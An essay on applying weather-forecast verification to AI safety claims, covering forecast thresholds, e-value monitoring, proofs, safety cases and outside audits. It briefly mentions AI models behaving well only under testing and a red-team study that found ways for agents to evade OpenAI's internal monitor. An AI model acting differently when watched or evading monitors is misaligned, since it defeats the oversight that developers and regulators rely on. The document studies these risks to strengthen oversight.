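It is better to build caution into the threshold than to exaggerate the forecast. A school and a publisher of crime fiction may want very different limits on violent content, and each can apply its own limit to the same honest forecast. No single exaggerated forecast would suit them both.

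The case for a biased forecast is stronger when the forecast is only a yes or a no. Thornes and Stephenson report that British road forecasters have traditionally predicted frost slightly too often, because an accident on an untreated road can cost a council millions in compensation. Baldwin and Kain argue that forecasters who issue yes-or-no warnings should consider how useful the warnings are to users, who cannot choose the threshold. A developer that announces only that its model is "safe to release" has also chosen a threshold for everyone, so it should publish the forecast rate as well.

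The threshold need not be exactly *C*/*L*, which is best for someone who cares only about the average loss. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025), a hazard strikes about one day in 30 and does ten times as much damage as protection costs. An imperfect forecaster has the lowest average monthly loss with false alarms on 8% of quiet days, and catches 47% of the events. Limiting the loss in a bad month takes a lower threshold, with false alarms on 23% of quiet days, which catches 75% of the events but raises the average loss by about a fifth. But if people start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms, a threshold above *C*/*L* may work better.

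### Monitoring after release

Once people are using the model, the developer can check whether the rate stays below the limit. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons why a model's behaviour may drift, including changes in use, updates to the model and changes in the documents it searches.

If a developer runs an ordinary significance test every week and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. The risk is 5% only if the developer tests once, at a time chosen in advance. If the developer tested each week's replies separately, with a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

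Testing all the data collected so far is better, but still unreliable. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated a comparison of two forecasters over 600 events. Running a 5% test three extra times before the end gave false alarms 12% of the time, and in other cases the rate reached 15%.

Their alternative is the e-value, which is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the harassment rate is at most 60 per 100,000, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 60. If the claim is true, the sceptic cannot expect to make a profit, no matter when the betting stops, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the sceptic's total after every reply and raise an alarm if it reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

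Suppose the sceptic suspects that the true rate is 120. Henzi and Ziegel's formula then multiplies the money by:

- 0.0012 / 0.0006 = 2 after a harassing reply
- 0.9988 / 0.9994, or about 0.9994, after any other reply

If the rate is exactly 60, the average multiplier is 0.0006 × 2 + 0.9994 × (0.9988 / 0.9994) = 1, so the bet is fair. Here are four days of 5,000 replies each:

| Day | Harassing replies | Day's multiplier | Sceptic's money |
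|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | £0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.38 | £5.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.59 | £8.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.19 | £25.83 |

The alarm sounds on the fourth day, after 22 cases in 20,000 replies, or 110 per 100,000.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the test less sensitive. If the developer had planned a single check after 20,000 replies, an ordinary test would have given a p-value of about 0.006. The e-value of 25.83 is equivalent to a p-value of 1/25.83, or 0.039. The difference may not matter much in practice. Henzi and Ziegel found that e-values and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions on rain forecasts for four European airports.

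A wrong guess about the rate does not cause extra false alarms, but it can prevent a true one. If the rate were 80, the sceptic who bet on 120 would tend to lose money and might never raise the alarm. The sceptic can guard against this by splitting the £1 between bets on several rates, because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

The 5% guarantee also requires that, whatever has happened so far, the next reply has at most a 60 in 100,000 chance of being harassment. If one quarrel produces five harassing replies in a row, the money grows 32-fold and the alarm sounds, even if the overall rate is well below the limit. Counting conversations instead of replies would avoid this problem.

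Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that such a guarantee can fail badly. They attached a monitor of this kind to a program that corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic, and ran it 135 times on real data they had not tampered with. If the monitor's assumption had held, they would have expected at most about seven runs to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data that satisfied the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor in this way and reporting how many alarms it raises on clean data. An AI developer could do this by replaying a quiet month of the previous model's conversations through the monitor.

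Monitoring also depends on the grader. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small sample of true labels in each period to correct a larger set of labels from a model. Its limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the model's labels are. But a few hundred true labels will usually contain no case of a misbehaviour that occurs 60 times in 100,000 replies, so they would reveal little about how many cases the grader misses.

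Their method tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the rate is 30 for ten weeks and then jumps to 120, the average takes another five weeks to reach 60. The developer can restart the calculation every month, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm.

The same approach can stop an individual task before it fails. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method in which a checker scores an AI system's work after every step. The monitor calculates how much more likely those scores would be in a failed task than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. It has to estimate these likelihoods from earlier tasks, which weakens the guarantee.

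### What formal proof can add

Monitoring reveals a broken limit only after some harm has occurred, whereas a proof could rule out the harm beforehand. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme of Dalrymple and colleagues aims to do this by proving that a system meets its safety specification within a world model.

The programme is most attractive for the kinds of failure that are hardest to forecast. A proof can cover a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a model cannot undermine it by behaving well in tests. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the approach in 2024, under Dalrymple's direction.

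Proofs have since become much easier to produce. AI now writes proofs millions of lines long in languages that let a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. But people must still check that the theorem means what they intended, which is hard when it concerns something as loosely defined as harassment. A developer could define harassment as whatever a certain grader flags and try to prove that the model never produces it, but the proof wouldn't rule out harassment that the grader misses.

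The world model is just as difficult to build. To prove that a chemistry answer will not help anyone make a weapon, a developer would need a model of what people know, what they can buy and what they might try. Barnett and Thiergart object to relying on safety tests because an AI system may find ways to cause harm that its evaluators never considered. The same objection applies to proofs, since a proof does not cover any route to harm that the world model leaves out.

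A programme based on proof would still need forecast verification. A supporter could argue that the world model need not be accurate as long as it errs on the side of caution, but somebody has to check whether it does. If the model gives probabilities, people can compare them with events, as they do with a weather model.

Proof is more practical for the ordinary software around the model, and forecasts can cover what the proofs leave out:

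| Part of the system | What to prove | What to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Email gateway | No message goes to an address outside the staff directory | How often the directory contains a wrong address |
| Filter | Every reply passes through it before a user sees it | What share of harassing replies it misses |
| Coding agent's workspace | The agent cannot change files outside it | How often staff grant wider access by mistake |
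| Language model | Very little about general behaviour, so far | How often each misbehaviour occurs |

### Combining them in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include both proofs and forecasts if the developer states how likely each premise is to be false. Suppose the claim is that no more than 60 harassing replies per 100,000 will reach users in the first month:

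| Premise | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes through the filter | Formal proof, assuming that engineers have set up the servers as described | 1% |
| The filter catches at least 80% of harassing replies | Test on replies that people have labelled | 5% |
| The model writes at most 300 harassing replies per 100,000 | Forecast of 120, with 95% of past rates no more than 2.5 times the forecast | 5% |

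If all three premises are true, at most 60 harassing replies get through (20% of 300). The chance that at least one premise is false is no more than 11% (1 + 5 + 5), whether or not the premises are independent. If holding the model back is a tenth as bad as breaking the limit, the developer can accept a risk of up to 10%, so this case does not yet justify release. Labelling more replies might reduce the doubt about the filter from 5% to 3%. The total would then be 9%, and the developer could release the model.

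These percentages are not equally trustworthy. The 5% for the forecast comes from a record, but the 1% for the proof is someone's judgement of how carefully the engineers set up the servers. The safety case should make this difference clear. Barnett and Thiergart would have outside experts review a developer's assumptions, and would halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

The developer should also decide before release how to respond to an alarm. In one of Han and Qu's runs, the monitor's automatic response made the largest error 12 times worse. If harassment seems to be rising, the developer could first make the filter stricter and withdraw the model only if the rate stays high. A false alarm would then block some replies instead of shutting down the whole service.

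## Who keeps the record and who checks it

A margin based on past errors is only as trustworthy as the record of those errors, and AI developers have so far kept that record themselves. Weather services also score many of their own forecasts, but their records are more credible because the services follow shared rules and publish enough for outsiders to redo the calculations.

### Who scores weather forecasts

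The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, sets rules for comparing global computer forecasts from different centres. Each centre calculates a standard set of scores for its own forecasts. For single-value forecasts, the centres exchange scores through the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has been the lead centre for this work since 2011, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* describes a similar arrangement for ensemble forecasts, in which centres upload their statistics and the agency publishes them. Both lead centres also have their own forecasts in the comparisons they run.

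The rules fix details that a centre could otherwise choose to its own advantage. A presentation by ECMWF (2011) lists several, including a common grid, a common climatology and shared lists of weather-balloon stations. Without a common climatology, a centre could make its forecasts look more skilful by comparing them with a poor climatology.

The joint working group behind the online verification guide develops methods but does not keep the scores. After its 2025 workshop, researchers drew up a plan to compare AI and physics-based models on one shared global dataset. According to the WMO, the plan is also meant to prevent developers from testing a model on its training data.

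One organisation, the National Hurricane Center, handles nearly every step of forecasting hurricanes and checking the forecasts. Its specialists forecast each storm's position and strongest wind every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the storm, the centre reviews all the available data and produces a "best track", its final estimate of where the storm went and how strong it was. It then scores its forecasts against that track. The UK's Met Office separates these roles a little more. Its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* uses storm positions reported by centres in Tokyo, Hawaii and Miami as the observations.

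| Forecasts | Who forecasts | Who observes | Who scores | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather | National and international centres | Weather stations, balloons and the centres' own analyses | Each centre, under common rules | Comparisons of standard scores |
| Hurricanes near the US | National Hurricane Center | The same centre, after the storm | The same centre, and anyone who downloads the data | A yearly report and a file of individual errors since 1970 |
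| Storms in the Met Office's global model | Met Office | Centres in other countries | Met Office | Seasonal error statistics |
| US tornado warnings | Local offices of the National Weather Service | Largely the same offices, from reports and damage surveys | National Weather Service | Results against official targets |

### What makes the hurricane record credible

The National Hurricane Center has less freedom to make its own results look good than the table suggests, because it set the scoring rules before the storms. Those rules matter because they determine which forecasts are scored. When a storm changes unexpectedly, the centre issues a special forecast between the regular ones. Until 2005, the special forecast overwrote the regular one in the database, so the centre lost the forecast that had gone wrong and kept one made later with more information. It now keeps and scores the original.

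Under another rule, the centre scores a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast was for. In the Atlantic in 2025 it scored 215 forecasts for 12 hours ahead but only 64 for five days ahead, largely because many storms did not last that long. The rule leaves some wrong forecasts out of this score, such as a forecast that a storm will reach Florida when it falls apart on the way. But it applies to every forecaster and every year, so nobody can use it to drop an embarrassing case.

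The centre's baseline for a storm's path is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model. It uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. The Atlantic version is based on storms from 1931 to 2004, so it does not improve as forecasts do. Some critics wanted a harder baseline, such as the average of several modern models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, defend CLIPER5 as a measure of how difficult a season was to forecast, but accept that it is less useful for judging a single storm. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the centre's own errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead.

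The report also shows that the centre missed both of its official targets for two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The targets were an average error of 52 nautical miles for position and 10 knots for wind.

| Two days ahead, Atlantic | Official error, 2020–24 | Official error, 2025 | Baseline error, 2020–24 | Baseline error, 2025 | Skill, 2020–24 | Skill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (nautical miles) | 58.7 | 53.4 | 203.1 | 190.6 | 71% | 72% |
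| Wind (knots) | 10.0 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 23.1 | 39% | 41% |

The wind errors rose by 37%, but the baseline's errors rose by 40%, so the forecasters' skill relative to the baseline went up slightly even though they missed their target badly. The storms were unusually hard to forecast, with 23 episodes of very rapid strengthening. A regulator who set AI developers a target for raw forecast error would have the same problem. A developer could forecast well and still miss the target because its new model was very different from the last one. It could also meet the target without any skill if it had hardly changed the model.

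### The 2026 hurricane season

These rules allowed a newcomer, Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, to compete with the official forecasters. The National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's weather model in 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model can give an extra day of warning.

A fair comparison gives every forecaster the same storms and information. The hurricane centre compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so Cangialosi and colleagues left those storms out of the comparison. Some computer models finish running about an hour after the official forecast is due. For these, the centre shifts the previous run to match the storm's current position, so that no model gains from information the forecasters did not have.

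The centre itself published the error figures for the Atlantic in 2025. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model missed by an average of 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 81.4 for the official forecasts. Five days ahead, the official forecasts were slightly better, missing by an average of 168.5 nautical miles, compared with 173.1 for DeepMind's model.

DeepMind's model did better still in 2026. It beat the official forecasts of storm paths by as much as 30% five days ahead and roughly matched them on wind, in results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled the results, which Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

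The 30% probably reflects the Pacific more than the Atlantic. The Atlantic had only ten named storms all season and one hurricane, Isaias in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Pacific had a record number. The model's five-day advantage in 2025 also came from the Pacific, where its error in the eastern part of the ocean was 22% below the official forecast's. There have been too few Atlantic storms for people in Florida to rely on the 30% figure yet.

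The comparison was also between the model alone and official forecasters who could see it, so the two were not independent. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, explained in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the centre added the model in 2026 to some of the averages its forecasters consult.

The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for a steadier forecast, as Lowry explains. Brown said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, whereas officials planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its forecasts at first shifted far more than the official one. The centre publishes measures of both error and consistency in its yearly report, so readers can judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

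Outsiders could check all this without asking permission, because the forecasts and storm positions are public. When Isaias struck Florida, the company HurriLab scored the ensembles within a week. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's models came first, other AI models second and the older physics-based ensembles a distant third. One storm is weak evidence, and people are most likely to look at scores after a storm that made the news. Franklin's running totals for the whole season are better evidence, and they favour the same model.

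Public scoring can also reveal a fault that a developer then fixes. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but its wind forecasts were worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. They already knew what those storms had done, so the correction still needs to be tested on new ones.

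### When a target changes the warnings

US tornado warnings have had official targets since a 1993 law on government performance. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) lists three main measures: the share of tornadoes with a warning, the share of warnings that were false alarms, and the average time between warning and tornado. A fourth measure, the critical success index, is the fraction Gilbert calculated for Finley's forecasts in 1884, before he corrected for chance.

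A weather office can improve one of these measures without learning anything about tornadoes. Suppose its forecasters can sort storms only by how strongly they rotate:

| Rotation | Storms | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 60 |
| Moderate | 200 | 40 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 20 |

If the office warns for strong and moderate rotation, it catches 83% of tornadoes and 67% of its warnings are false. If it warns only for strong rotation, the share of false warnings falls to 40%, but it misses half the tornadoes.

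Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) finds that the largest changes in performance between 1986 and 2016 came in 2012, when the service shortened its standard warnings and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with a warning and the average lead time. A single published measure can therefore improve while people get less warning. This doesn't prove that a target distorted the warnings, because the targets covered all three measures and the service may have had good reasons for the change.

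The targets also use the same measures whatever a tornado's strength or its effect on life and property, an objection Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) raise in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*. Missing a brief tornado in an empty field therefore counts as much as missing a violent one heading for a town. An AI developer with a single target for all misbehaviour could likewise meet it by reducing mild insults without reducing the rare, serious cases.

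### Who can check an AI developer

An AI developer usually issues the forecast, trains the grader, holds the conversations and calculates the score. OpenAI has published more than most, but its record still differs from the hurricane centre's:

| | Hurricane centre | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study | OpenAI's later system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions shared with other forecasters | Yes | No | No |
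| Forecast archived before the outcome | Yes | Yes, in a public registry | Yes, in a dated document that OpenAI can edit |
| Observations open to outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Baseline | Statistical model built on storms up to 2004 | Previous model's measured rate | Previous model in the same simulation |
| Bad results published | Yes | Yes | Few, because few forecasts have been checked |

The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows why it is hard to build a long record from such documents. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test questions change. The figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models.

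The card does have a public list of changes, which is good practice. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of medical questions after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. But earlier that month it had removed what it called a "metric comparison plot" to reduce confusion, and readers who have only the current card cannot see what the plot showed. Keeping a permanent copy of every version would solve this at almost no cost.

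OpenAI already collects some of the observations a better record would need. It monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. Before the next release, OpenAI could forecast how many tasks in 100,000 this monitoring will flag, then publish the actual count a month later.

Governments mostly have access to the models, not to users' conversations with them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2. In the United States, NIST's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government testers can use this access to find dangerous abilities, but they would need the developer's logs to count how often a model harasses its users.

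METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has looked more closely inside two companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it.

In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is the kind of error an outside checker is meant to correct. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative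 from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, though this is still better than having only the company's account.

European law requires monitoring after release but not forecasts. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

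Incident reports are a poor substitute for measured rates. Ten reports of serious harm could come from a thousand conversations or a billion, and a developer that looks harder for incidents will report more. If the law also required a forecast rate for a few named harms, and later a count of those harms and the number of conversations checked, regulators could use the results to judge the developer's next safety claim.

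### Prediction evaluations

Chan has proposed a method called a prediction evaluation, which lets a regulator judge a developer's forecasts without seeing any private conversations. The developer submits a model with its own test results. The regulator then writes a second, more varied set of tests and describes them to the developer in detail, but does not let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions.

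If the developer does little better than chance, it probably does not understand how its model behaves outside the situations it has tested. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. The results come before the release, while forecasts of real use are scored weeks after it.

A regulator would have to choose the baseline carefully. Chan gives 50% as the accuracy to expect from chance on yes-or-no questions, but Gilbert's objection to Finley applies. If the model succeeds on 180 of 200 tests, a developer who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. The result would also be unreliable if there were too few questions. On 40 evenly balanced questions, someone tossing a coin has about a 13% chance of getting at least 24 right. The regulator could do better by asking developers for probabilities and grading them with a proper scoring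 rule.

Chan suggests a control group as a more demanding baseline. The group would know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. A developer that cannot forecast better than this group has gained little from its inside knowledge.

He also has serious doubts about the whole idea. A developer that is unsure how its model will behave could simply run more tests, without predicting anything. If the results are good, the model may be safe enough even if some of them surprised the developer. If all developers predict about equally well, one study would teach regulators most of what they could learn.

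A developer could also cheat by secretly running tests very like the regulator's, so Chan suggests limiting the developer's time, computing power and access to the model. Limits that are too strict would make even a well-understood model impossible to predict. A regulator might also want to punish underestimates of dangerous abilities more heavily than overestimates, but Chan notes that this would encourage developers to exaggerate. He suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for developers who repeatedly overestimate.

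The link to real use is the weakest part of the proposal. A developer who cannot predict the results of the regulator's tests probably cannot predict how its model will behave in public use either. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the regulator's tests may resemble the developer's own far more than they resemble a month of real conversations. Prediction evaluations would work best as an early check on a new developer or a new kind of model, while a record of forecasts about real use builds up.

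### Arrangements that could work now

A developer could start by depositing each forecast, sealed, with an outside registry before release. The registry would open it when the measuring period ends. The developer would not have to announce an embarrassing number on launch day or show competitors what it expects. This costs almost nothing, and no user's conversation leaves the company.

A developer could abuse sealing by depositing three forecasts for the same behaviour, say 20, 50 and 125 per 100,000, and later opening only the most accurate. At least one of them would be within a factor of 1.6 of any rate between about 12.5 and 200. The registry should therefore accept one forecast per behaviour, publish a list of all deposits and open every one on a fixed date. Sealing also delays information that might have affected customers' decision to use the model, so it suits ordinary misbehaviour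 better than serious dangers.

A sealed forecast does not prevent the developer from miscounting the outcome, so an outside auditor could check the count inside the developer's systems. The auditor would choose a random sample of conversations, run the frozen grader on them, have people read the flagged replies, and take away only the counts. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of harassment, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 127 flagged replies, which two people could read in a day or so. Looking for cases the grader missed would take much longer.

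The auditor also needs to know that the logs are complete. It could hold some ordinary-looking conversations through normal customer accounts and check that they appear in the logs. If a tenth of all conversations were missing at random, an auditor that planted 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding them all.

Privacy is the strongest objection to this arrangement. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and many would not want a stranger to read what they wrote, even under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor could sample only from users who have agreed, but those users may behave differently from everyone else. A second automated grader, chosen by the auditor, could check the other conversations without anyone reading them, but then nobody could confirm its mistakes.

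Companies will also cite secrecy, as Anthropic did with METR. The objection is weaker here, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a count of harassing replies. The auditor and the developer should agree before the work starts to publish the forecast, the count and the score, whatever they turn out to be. It would also help if a regulator chose the auditor, since a developer that picks and pays its own can replace one that finds too many problems.

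Shared public prompts avoid most of the privacy problem. Volunteers could agree to publish their conversations, every developer could forecast how its model will reply to them, and anyone with access to the models could count the results. Of these arrangements, only this one lets outsiders compare developers directly, and it is the closest equivalent to the common grid and climatology that weather centres use. Old public conversations already give rough estimates for OpenAI's models, though recent private ones are more accurate.

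Developers can train on anything public, so an organiser could collect new conversations for each round and publish them only after the developers have finalised their models and forecasts. The organiser would have to pay for recruitment several times a year, and volunteers who know that strangers will read their words are unlikely to ask about the things that worry regulators most. A secret set of conversations would stay useful for longer, but running it on a company's servers would show the company the questions.

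Developers could also copy the WMO's lead centres at little expense. They would agree on definitions for perhaps five kinds of misbehaviour, count the cases in their own logs and send their forecasts and counts to one body, which would publish them together. Companies could still cheat, as a weather centre could, but outside audits of a few entries each year would discourage it. Agreeing on the definitions would be hardest, because companies have different rules about what their models may say.

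Any of these records would grow slowly. Barnett and Thiergart worry that models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations to establish a track record. OpenAI made at least eight major releases between August 2025 and November 2026, while the hurricane centre issued 240 forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season alone, and it usually issues about 325. Developers could gather evidence faster by forecasting next month's rate for models already in use. That would test how well they anticipate changes in what people ask, but not how well they anticipate a new model.
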